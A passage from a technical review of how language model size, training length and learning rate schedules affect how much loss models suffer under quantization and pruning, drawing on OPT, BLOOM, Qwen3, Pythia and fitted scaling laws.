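| 6.7B | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 13B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 30B | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 66B | 0.02 | 0.42 | 2.47 |
| 175B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

With a tolerance of 0.10 nats, only the 30B and 175B models stay within the limit at 3 bits under GPTQ. The smallest model exceeds it even at 4 bits, although GPTQ left the embeddings at 16 bits and embeddings make up a larger share of a small model. The 66B model is a clear exception to the trend of larger models tolerating more compression. Frantar and colleagues found that many units in its early layers never activate, and suggested that this makes it harder to compress. Plain rounding shows no steady trend with model size.

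For BLOOM, their results on C4 give a cleaner picture:

| BLOOM size | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | Plain rounding, 4 bits | Plain rounding, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 1.1B | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| 7.1B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 176B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3.93 |

The largest model loses the least in the first three columns and by far the most in the last. As with pruning, a crude method can reverse how model sizes rank in tolerance to compression once it does serious damage.

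A careless implementation of GPTQ could also reverse the result. GPTQ repeatedly updates an inverse matrix, which accumulates numerical errors, and Frantar and colleagues found that these errors almost certainly spoil at least a few layers in models above a few billion parameters. They avoided the problem by computing the rows they needed in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, which is more stable. Without that step, large models would have looked fragile because of numerical errors unrelated to their weights.

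### Low-precision activations reverse the trend

Storing activations as well as weights in 8 bits lets the hardware multiply small integers, which is faster. *Exploring Post-training Quantization in LLMs from Comprehensive Study to Low Rank Compensation* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also known as ZeroQuant-V2, tested weights and activations separately. It used plain rounding, with one scale per matrix row for weights and one per token for activations. The loss increases below come from perplexities averaged over three test texts.

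| Model | 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 16-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| OPT-13B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| OPT-30B | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| OPT-66B | 1.12 | 4.00 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| BLOOM-3B | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In BLOOM, the increase from 4-bit weights gets smaller with each larger model, but the increase from 8-bit activations is about 15 times as large in the 176B model as in the 1.7B. The same reversal is much more severe in OPT. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the wider range of activation values in larger models, which stretches the grid as the large weight did in the example above.

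They also suspect a fault specific to OPT. In every OPT model except the 350M, the normalisation layers' scaling weights are all exactly 1 and their biases all 0, which suggests that training never properly adjusted them. This could help explain why OPT fails so much worse than BLOOM, and it's a reason not to treat OPT's numbers as typical of large models.

### Outlier features and the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

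Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *LLM.int8()*, that a few activation dimensions widen the quantization grid. These dimensions, which they call outlier features, hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest. If ordinary activations lie between −3 and 3 and one outlier reaches 60, an 8-bit grid scaled to the outlier has a step of 60/127, or 0.47. The ordinary values fall on only 13 of the 255 levels, which is less than 4 bits of precision.

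Giving each token its own scale does not help, because the outliers are in the same dimensions for most tokens, so almost every token's vector contains one.

Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the positions in a text. They examined ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with such features jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. A 6.7B model had about 150,000 outlier values in a 2,048-token text, all in six dimensions. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, whereas zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

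In a separate test, they quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token and each weight column. Loss rose by 0.33 nats at 125M, 0.06 at 1.3B, 0.04 at 2.7B, 0.06 at 6.7B and 0.28 at 13B, so the smallest and largest models did worst. They then kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the values, at 16 bits. This cut the increase to 0.01 nats or less at every size, which is strong evidence that the outliers caused the 13B model's loss increase.

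Dettmers and colleagues qualify the well-known threshold of 6.7 billion parameters in the same paper. When they plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of size, the sudden jump became a smooth curve. The number of outlier features also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but it did not rise steadily with size. They concluded that size is only one of several factors, which include the amount and quality of training data.

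### Ahmadian and colleagues vary the training recipe

BLOOM-176B is well above the threshold and still tolerates 8-bit activations fairly well. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) asked whether choices made during training explain such differences. They trained 17 models ranging from 410 million to 52 billion parameters. The 410M models lost almost no performance under quantization, so the researchers used 6-billion-parameter models for the controlled comparison, all with the same architecture and trained for up to 75,000 steps.

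They varied weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off units during training), gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) and the 16-bit number format used in training. They then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits, with no special treatment for outliers, and measured the average relative change in accuracy over eight tasks.

| Training choice varied | Setting and change in accuracy |
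|---|---|
| Weight decay, no clipping | 0.1: −0.09%; 0.01: −0.26%; 0.001: −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0: +0.32%; 0.1: +0.31%; 0.4: −0.27%; 0.8: −0.57% |
| Gradient clipping, weight decay 0.001 | on: +0.41%; off: −1.36% |
| Number format, weight decay 0.1 | bf16: +0.32%; fp16: −0.76% |
| Number format, weight decay 0.01 | bf16: +0.77%; fp16: −1.73% |

The bf16 format covers a wider range of values than fp16, which makes training more numerically stable. OPT and BLOOM also encode word positions differently, but this difference had no notable effect.

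Quantization can't really have improved the models, so the small gains in the table suggest that differences of a few tenths of a per cent are noise. The larger differences are more convincing, but even the worst recipe lost less than 2%. None of these runs reproduced the collapse seen in large OPT models, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what caused it.

The larger models provide better evidence. Ahmadian and colleagues used their best settings to train models of 6, 13 and 52 billion parameters for more than 200,000 steps. The 52B model lost only about 0.26% in accuracy when its weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. This counterexample shows that scale alone does not make a model fragile, but such losses are too small to rank the sizes by tolerance, so they are not evidence that larger models are more tolerant.

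### Predicting quantization loss from more than size

*Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* (2024) separates the size of the rounding error from the model's response to it. The study covers 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters from the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, in 36 number formats. It measures rounding error relative to the weights, as a signal-to-quantization-noise ratio in decibels:

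SQNR = 20 log₁₀( ‖w‖ / ‖Q(w) − w‖ )

where w holds all the quantized weights and Q(w) their rounded values. An SQNR of 20 dB means that the error is a tenth as large as the weights. The worked group above, without its large value, has about 25 dB at 4 bits and 17 dB at 3.

For a given format, the SQNR was roughly the same in every family and at every size, so larger models do not have smaller relative rounding errors. If quantization degrades them less, it must be because the same relative error does less harm to their predictions.

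The study measured this directly by moving each model's weights in random directions and recording the loss. The loss stayed nearly flat at first, then rose faster than the square of the distance, and finally levelled off. Within a family, the flat region was generally wider in larger models. OPT was an exception in one of the two comparisons, which fits that family's lack of a trend under plain rounding.

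This shape also limits the rule that removing one bit quadruples the loss increase. Below about 20 dB, linear and quadratic approximations no longer described the loss well. The shape also explains why GPTQ helped OPT-1.3B greatly at 3 bits but only slightly at 6, 4 and 2. At 6 and 4 bits the model was still on the flat part, and at 2 bits it was past the rise with either method. At 3 bits, GPTQ moved the weights in a direction in which the rise came later, even though it usually made the weight error larger.

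The study then trained a statistical model to predict the loss after GPTQ. Its inputs include the parameter count, the original loss, the SQNR, the number format, the block size and the local slope of the loss. Predictions were reasonably accurate for Pythia-1B and MPT-7B, two models from families outside its training data. But the inputs also include the loss after plain rounding, so a tester has to quantize a model that way before predicting its loss after GPTQ. Two test models are also too few to establish that the method works across families.

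### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters

The Qwen3 family, released in 2025, covers a wide range of model sizes. Chen and colleagues quantized the weights of five Qwen3 models with HPTQ, a variant of GPTQ. HPTQ uses one step size for each matrix and stores common values in fewer bits than rare ones, so a large weight can take a long code without making the grid coarser. It adjusts the step size until the average number of bits meets the target.

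*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary GPTQ with groups of 128 and also included the 32B model. The table gives both studies' loss increases on WikiText-2, in nats. The HPTQ targets are 4.125, 3.125 and 2.125 bits.

| Qwen3 size | HPTQ, 4 bits | HPTQ, 3 bits | HPTQ, 2 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.08 | 0.41 | 2.01 | 0.19 | 7.04 |
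| 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.16 | 3.67 |
| 4B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 2.66 |
| 8B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 1.68 |
| 14B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 32B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 | 1.62 |

With a tolerance of 0.10 nats and linear interpolation, the HPTQ inflection points are at 4.1, 3.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 bits, from the smallest model to the largest. This supports the claim that larger models reach the inflection point at fewer bits, but most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Under GPTQ at 2 bits, the 32B model does worse than the 14B.

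The results on C4 at 2 bits are similar for models up to 8B, but the 14B model loses slightly more than the 8B. At 3 bits, the 14B model loses 0.13 nats, compared with 0.05 for the 8B. The 0.13 figure is based on a perplexity of 13.97, which may be a copying error because the same table also lists 13.97 for the 8B model at 2 bits on WikiText-2.

At 2 bits, the quantization method can matter as much as model size. Chen and colleagues measured an increase of 0.36 nats for the 8B model with HPTQ and 1.78 nats with GPTQ. The 1.7B model degrades less with HPTQ than the 8B model does with GPTQ.

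Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are more stable under quantization, citing a drop on MMLU at 4 bits of about 1% for the 14B model and about 10% for the 0.6B model. Their table also shows a larger drop for the smaller model, but the gap is narrower than they report. The 14B model's score falls 1.1 points, from 78.5 to 77.4, and the 0.6B model's score falls 3.1 points, from 47.1 to 44.0.

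*INT v.s. FP* (2025) extends the range to 235 billion parameters by converting models directly to several 4-bit formats, without calibration. NVFP4 and NVINT4 share a scale among 16 values, and MXINT4 among 32. The INT formats space their levels evenly, while NVFP4 places them closer together near zero. The loss increases in nats on WikiText-2 are:

| Qwen3 size | NVFP4 | NVINT4 | MXINT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
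| 0.6B | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| 1.7B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 4B | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 8B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 14B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| 32B | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 30B, 3B active | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 235B, 22B active | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among the six dense models, the increase falls steadily with size in NVFP4 and levels off after 4B in NVINT4. In MXINT4 it more than doubles between 8B and 14B. The 235B model does worse than every model from 4B to 32B in both NV formats. Because its design differs from the dense models', this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is evidence against extending the trend from small models to very large ones.

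Quantizing activations to 8 bits does much less damage in Qwen3 than it did in OPT. Zheng and colleagues used SmoothQuant, which shrinks large activations and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. With weights and activations both at 8 bits, the loss of the Qwen3 base models, which have had no instruction training, rose by only 0.02 to 0.06 nats, with no steady trend from 0.6B to 14B. Reducing the weights to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit activations raised the loss of the 14B base model by 1.83 nats, more than twice the increase in the 0.6B base model. In the same test, the loss of the instruction-trained 14B model rose by only 0.24 nats, and it was the most tolerant model in its series. The two 14B models therefore support opposite conclusions about whether larger models tolerate compression better.

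Zheng and colleagues also report that Qwen3 is more fragile than Llama 3 at 3 bits, and suggest that more thorough training has left it with less redundancy. They compare 8B models quantized with AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most to the activations. On C4, Llama 3's loss rose by 0.23 nats and the Qwen3 base model's by 0.83. However, at every model size, the reported AWQ results for Qwen3 are worse with one scale for each group of 128 weights than with one per channel, although finer scales should help. The two sets of results may have been switched, or the grouped runs may have had a fault. With the per-channel result, Qwen3's increase is 0.33 nats, much closer to Llama 3's.

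## Separating size from the amount of training

Developers often train every model in a family on the same number of tokens, so the larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 1,875 per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. If the 12B model tolerates compression better, the reason could be its size, or it could be that training on fewer tokens per parameter left more of its weights contributing little to its output. Comparing the finished models cannot separate these two explanations, because tokens per parameter fall in proportion as size rises.

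Differences in the amount of training do not explain every result. Llama 3 8B and 70B were trained on similar numbers of tokens, so the 70B model had about a ninth as many per parameter, yet its loss rose more when pruned with Wanda. But for quantization, two groups have fitted formulas in which more training increases the damage enough to cancel the advantage of size when training tokens grow in proportion to parameters.

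### Two fitted laws for quantization

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, model the loss increase as

ΔL = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/g)

N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and P is the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other four symbols are fitted constants. C sets the overall scale, a (the token exponent) sets how fast the loss increase grows with training, b (the size exponent) sets how fast it shrinks with model size, and g sets how fast it shrinks as bits are added. With the fitted g of 0.5907, removing one bit multiplies the loss increase by 5.4.

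Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, use the same terms for size and tokens but a power of the bit width:

ΔL = k × Dᵃ / (Nᵇ × Pᶜ)

Here k is the scale, fitted at 0.017, and c is the bit exponent, fitted at 5.4967. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the loss increase by 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
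|---|---|---|
| Models | own models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters | Pythia at 160M, 410M, 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B |
| Training | separate runs on 1.5, 3, 6, 13 and 26 billion tokens | 20 checkpoints per size, up to 206 billion tokens |
| Quantization | GPTQ, several widths including 3 and 6 bits | GPTQ at 2, 3 and 4 bits |
| Token exponent a | 0.5068 | 0.5251 |
| Size exponent b | 0.3439 | 0.2261 |

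Both designs vary model size and the number of training tokens separately, which is not possible with a set of finished models. Kumar and colleagues report that their formula explains 97% of the variance in their fitted points. They describe the two exponents as similar and the law as roughly a power of tokens per parameter. That description would be exact if the exponents were equal, but the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 matters.

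### Ten times the parameters

Suppose N rises tenfold. If D stays the same, the formula multiplies the loss increase by 10^(−b), so the larger model always does better. If D also rises tenfold, keeping tokens per parameter fixed, the factor is 10^(a−b). The reason is easier to see with the formula rearranged:

ΔL = C × (D/N)ᵃ × N^(a−b) × e^(−P/g)

When the ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) is fixed, model size affects quantization tolerance only through the factor N^(a−b). Larger models then tolerate quantization better if the token exponent a is less than the size exponent b, equally well if the two are equal, and worse if a is greater.

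Ouyang and colleagues also fitted their formula to the 4-bit results alone, once for each of three quantization methods. The table includes those fits.

| Fit | a | b | Tenfold size, same tokens | Tenfold size, same tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.344 | × 0.45 | × 1.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, all bit widths | 0.525 | 0.226 | × 0.59 | × 1.99 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.655 | 0.384 | × 0.41 | × 1.87 |
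| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.595 | 0.399 | × 0.40 | × 1.57 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 0.574 | 0.284 | × 0.52 | × 1.95 |

If a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens loses 0.05 nats when quantized, the first fit predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model would lose 0.023 nats after the same 20 billion tokens and 0.073 after 200 billion. The second fit predicts 0.030 and 0.100. In all five fits, the larger model loses more than the smaller one when training grows in proportion to size. However, the last four fits use the same Pythia checkpoints, so the evidence is closer to two independent results than five.

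The same calculation gives the shift in the inflection point. Under the first formula, for any fixed loss tolerance, a model ten times larger reaches the tolerance 0.47 bits lower than the small model if both are trained on the same number of tokens, but 0.22 bits higher if both are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Under the second formula, if the small model reaches the tolerance at 4 bits, the larger one reaches it at 3.6 bits with equal tokens and at 4.5 bits with equal tokens per parameter.

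Real model families often fall between the two cases. A model ten times larger keeps some advantage as long as its training tokens grow by a factor of less than 10^(b/a), which is 4.8 in the first fit and 2.7 in the second.

An earlier version of the Pythia study, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), tabulates how much training it would take for 4-bit quantization to cost 0.2 nats. Dividing by model size shows the reversal directly:

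| Model size | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.4 trillion | 1,442 |
| 7B | 4.5 trillion | 644 |
| 70B | 17.3 trillion | 248 |
| 405B | 48.5 trillion | 120 |

The larger model can take more training in total before it reaches the tolerance, but much less in proportion to its size.

Heavier training can even make a quantized model worse outright. More tokens lower the uncompressed loss by less and less, while the damage from quantization keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues saw the quantized loss turn upwards in their most heavily trained small models, and derived the number of tokens at which this happens:

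D_crit = (βB × Nᵇ × e^(P/g) / (aC))^(1/(a+β))

where B/D^β is the part of the uncompressed loss that more data can remove. With their constants, one extra bit raises D_crit 5.4-fold, while ten times the parameters raises it only 2.2-fold.

None of these formulas should be used to predict absolute numbers for a new model. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend heavily on the architecture and data, and they fitted an extra offset in the exponent that the printed formula omits. The Pythia coefficients fail on Llama 3 8B, which had about 2,000 tokens per parameter. At 3 bits they predict an increase of about 2 nats, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported 0.23 with AWQ. Ouyang and colleagues refitted the coefficients for Llama and Qwen models, so the form of the formula may apply more widely than its fitted values. However, the calculation above depends on those values, specifically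 on the sign of a − b.

### Does the damage come from tokens or from the learning rate?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so a model trained on more tokens has often also reached a lower learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the falling learning rate causes most of the damage that the two laws attribute to the number of training tokens.

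Researchers quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. The most informative case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The error from 4-bit quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply when it fell. In the four OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the error from 3-bit quantization rose gradually while the learning rate decayed slowly, then sharply during a short, steep decay.

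Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues express this error as a percentage of the uncompressed loss. Since that loss falls during the decay, the percentage would rise slightly even if the increase in nats stayed the same. If the loss fell from 3.0 to 2.7, an increase of 0.1 nats would rise from 3.3% to 3.7% of it. This effect is far too small to explain the jumps.

They tested the claim more directly in controlled runs. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, branched off at several points and lowered the rate to zero in each branch. The branches ended with similar quantization errors, even though the longest used about ten times as many training tokens as the shortest. They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison at 70 and 160 million parameters. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run,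 damage grew with the number of training tokens, as before. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model.

This matters for the tenfold calculation because it reduces the token exponent, a. If a were zero and the size exponent, b, stayed the same, a tenfold increase in size would cut damage by 41% to 55%, whether tokens or tokens per parameter were held fixed. But both groups fitted a and b together, and b might also change under another schedule. Two model sizes are not enough to measure b.

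The objection is stronger against Ouyang and colleagues' law than against Kumar and colleagues'. Ouyang and colleagues took successive checkpoints from single training runs, so their later checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more tokens, and their data cannot separate the two effects. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each token budget, which avoids comparing unfinished runs with finished ones. They also replaced the cosine schedule with a linear decay and still saw damage grow with tokens, though only in their 30M model. Together with the slower growth at 70M, this suggests that tokens have some effect of their own, at least in very small models that have trained for a long time.

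Further evidence for this effect comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which reports that adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's weights raises perplexity by an amount that grows steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. This rules out the explanation that longer training merely produces weights with larger rounding errors.

Both sides can appeal to the same mechanism. When compression moves the weights by a small vector Δ, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the loss increase near the end of training as

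ΔL ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. Quantization does more damage if it moves the weights further or if the loss curves more steeply around them. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160M model, average curvature stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. Models that trained at higher peak learning rates moved further when quantized but lost less, because the loss around them was flatter. The local learning coefficient, a related measure, also grows during training.

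A short run of SmolLM3 3B fits the learning-rate account less well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares a constant learning rate with one that falls after step 1,000 and reports similar curvature for both. The run used different training data from the original and lasted only about 2,000 steps, probably too few to show the effect.

Other training choices change the damage at a fixed size and token count:

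- Peak learning rate: in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs, a rate of 0.003 gave lower quantization error than 0.001 at similar uncompressed loss. They found the same ordering of rates in OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens.
- Weight decay: larger values also helped, as Ahmadian and colleagues had found, but less than the learning rate did.
- Optimizer: in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M by between 10.2% and 14.6%, depending on the optimizer. That is 0.10 to 0.14 nats.
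- Weight averaging: at 3 bits, averaging checkpoints from the constant phase gave a 160M model a lower loss than lowering the learning rate did, although the averaged model was worse before quantization.

Watts and colleagues give the clearest sign that the number of training tokens does not determine the damage from compression. They took an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, or 4,000 per parameter. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens, just over 1% more, with an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss. At 4 bits, its benchmark performance dropped 40% less than after the same extra training with the standard recipe.

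Later stages of training also affect how well a model tolerates compression. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantization, training on reasoning data increased it greatly, and instruction training reduced it again. A model family is therefore a poor test of the effect of size if its large and small models went through different stages.

The learning rate confounds comparisons between model sizes as well as within a run. Developers usually choose lower peak rates for larger models, which on this evidence would make the larger models look more fragile. This bias is in the opposite direction to the token confound, and nobody can tell from the finished models which effect is larger.

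### Size and training in pruning

Pruning comparisons have the same problem, and it is often worse because they mix models of different ages. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B stays flat until 50–60% of the model is removed, while LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini decline sooner. The second pair is smaller, but also newer and more heavily trained, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

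Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, varied the two separately. They pruned Pythia models of 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters, each after about 34, 134 and 300 billion tokens, by magnitude pruning across the whole model. They then measured the loss on reference answers to 64 problems each in mathematics, code and question answering. Their formula multiplies an amplitude, which depends on the model, by a density term, which depends on the share removed:

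ΔL = A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

A = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × starting loss + β₃ × tokens

Here d is the share of weights kept (the density), so A is the predicted increase when 30% are gone. The exponent γ sets how steeply damage grows, and is 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. Doubling the share removed therefore multiplies the damage by about 13 and 8. Size and tokens enter as logarithms, and the formula rescales all three inputs to a common range before applying the fitted coefficients β₁ to β₃. Undoing that rescaling gives the effect of each input, with the other two held fixed:

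| Change in the model | Mathematics, nats at 30% removed | Code, nats at 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +0.52 | +0.45 |
| Ten times the tokens | +0.78 | +1.08 |
| Starting loss 0.1 nats lower | −0.23 | −0.32 |

At the same starting loss, the formula predicts more damage for a model with more parameters, but a larger model normally starts with a lower loss. For mathematics, with the same number of training tokens, the formula predicts less damage for a model ten times larger only if its starting loss is at least 0.23 nats lower. With the same number of tokens per parameter, the gap has to be at least 0.57 nats. For code, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.48 nats. As in quantization, the benefit of size has more to offset when the amount of training grows with it. The formula's inputs are correlated, though, so its coefficients don't show what would happen if only one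 input changed.

The formula predicts well for models similar to those used to fit its coefficients and poorly for others. The table compares its average error with that of a median curve, which gives the median loss increase at each share removed and ignores the model's size and training.

| Test | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new checkpoints, 160M to 1.4B: formula | 0.073 | 0.104 | 0.179 |
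| Same checkpoints: median curve | 0.145 | 0.212 | 0.186 |
| Three other new checkpoints: formula | 0.243 | 0.236 | 0.678 |
| Same checkpoints: median curve | 0.277 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B: Pythia coefficients | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B: refitted formula | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.062 |

All errors are in nats. The fit is worst for question answering because its loss falls at some levels of pruning and rises at others, which no multiple of a single rising curve can describe. In four cases, pruning lowered the question-answering loss of OLMo 3 32B without raising the share of exactly correct answers.

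The fitted effect of size extrapolates poorly to larger models. Cheng and colleagues fitted a separate regression on size, tokens and starting loss for each share removed, then tested the regressions on Pythia 6.9B, which is about five times larger than any model in the fit. The errors were 0.23, 0.19 and 0.96 nats for the three tasks, compared with 0.05, 0.07 and 0.15 for the median curve. Accounting for the model's size and training made the predictions worse, so the effect of size fitted between 160M and 1.4B is not a reliable guide to what happens at 7B, let alone 70B.

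The coefficients also depend on the pruning method. Coefficients fitted to magnitude pruning gave errors of 0.19 to 0.27 nats when applied to Wanda. When Wanda removed 35% of the weights, the loss on mathematics rose by 0.12 nats in a 160M checkpoint, 0.27 in a 410M checkpoint and at most 0.06 in the 1B and 1.4B checkpoints. The 410M checkpoint had been trained on more tokens than the 160M, which may be why its loss rose more.

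Cheng and colleagues also pruned newer families. With 30% removed, from the smallest Gemma 3 model (270M) to the largest (27B), loss on mathematics rose by 3.49, 1.31, 0.83, 0.68 and 4.04 nats. Among models of about 30 billion parameters, the increase ranged from 0.01 nats in OLMo 3 32B to 4.04 in Gemma 3 27B. Such a large difference between families is a good reason to distrust any size trend whose small models come from one family and large ones from another.

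### A design that separates the two

A tester who can train models needs a grid in which size and tokens vary independently. The cells below give tokens per parameter for one workable choice:

| Parameters | 8 billion tokens | 32 billion tokens | 128 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 400 million | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 1.6 billion | 5 | 20 | 80 |

Within each column, model size changes while the number of training tokens stays fixed, and within each row, the number of tokens changes while size stays fixed. Along the diagonal of 80s, size changes while tokens per parameter stay fixed. Watts and colleagues trained models along one such diagonal, with 20M, 60M and 150M parameters at about 800 tokens per parameter, but used them to compare optimizers after fine-tuning.

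1. Use one tokenizer, data mixture, optimizer and weight decay throughout.
2. Train each size once at a constant learning rate. Branch off shortly before 8, 32 and 128 billion tokens, and lower the rate to zero over the same share of each run. This takes about a fifth fewer training tokens than nine separate runs.
3. Compress only the finished branches, so that every model has completed the same schedule.
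4. Repeat the grid with a second peak learning rate, and repeat the corner cells with new random seeds.
5. Sweep the compression level as usual and record ΔL at several levels, as well as the inflection point at several tolerances.
6. At each level, fit ln ΔL = constant + a ln D − b ln N, and report a, b and a − b with their uncertainty.

With Kumar and colleagues' exponents, damage along the diagonal should rise by 57% from the smallest model to the largest. If tokens have no effect under this schedule but the size exponent holds, damage should fall by 61%. Even fairly noisy measurements on a grid this small could distinguish the two accounts. If the value of a differs between the two peak learning rates, the tester should report it separately for each.

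For researchers who can't afford to train their own models, the public Pythia checkpoints are the best substitute. They can separate the effect of size from that of training stage, but not the effect of token count from that of learning rate, because the learning rate fell during each run. It also helps to compare the checkpoint files before using them, because Cheng and colleagues found that the 2.8B checkpoints published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights. A tester who trusted the labels would conclude that nearly nine times as much training had no effect.

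## Why a larger network may have capacity to spare

Larger OPT and BLOOM models usually tolerate careful weight compression better than smaller ones, while Llama 3 70B often tolerates it worse than the 8B model. The usual explanation for the OPT and BLOOM results is that large networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need for the function they have learned. But this explains a trend with size only if larger models have a greater proportion of spare weights, which does not follow from the existence of spare weights alone.

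### Spare weights and the spare share

Suppose a network's output depends on two of its weights, u and v, only through their sum. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so one number could replace both. This kind of redundancy makes compression possible.

A network may be able to lose either of two weights but not both. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output a + b − ab, where the weights a and b both equal 1. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if either weight is set to zero, but it falls to 0 if both are. Testing each weight separately would therefore wrongly suggest that both could be removed.

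A larger model learns more than a smaller one, so it needs more weights. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 400 million of its weights, 60% are spare. If a 10-billion-parameter model needs 4 billion, 60% are still spare. If it needs 6 billion, only 40% are spare, even though the number of spare weights has risen from 600 million to 4 billion.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) present some evidence that the capacity a model needs grows more slowly than its size. They calculated an upper limit on the information a model has taken from its training text. The calculation uses a hypothetical sender who transmits the text to a receiver while both train identical copies of the model, coding each token with the model as it stands at that moment. The length of the message is the sum of the losses over all of training. Coding the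 same text with the finished model takes a shorter message, and the limit is the difference between the two lengths. For a hypothetical model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, an average loss of 3.0 during training and a final loss of 2.5 give a difference of 10 billion nats, which is 14.4 billion bits, or about 14 bits per weight.

In Pythia checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the upper limit on information content grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. The fitted curve gives 19 bits per weight at 1 billion parameters and 6 bits at 10 billion. It falls to 4 bits only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, more than any Pythia model has. This trend gives some support to the claim that larger models have spare capacity, but the true information content could grow differently from its upper limit.

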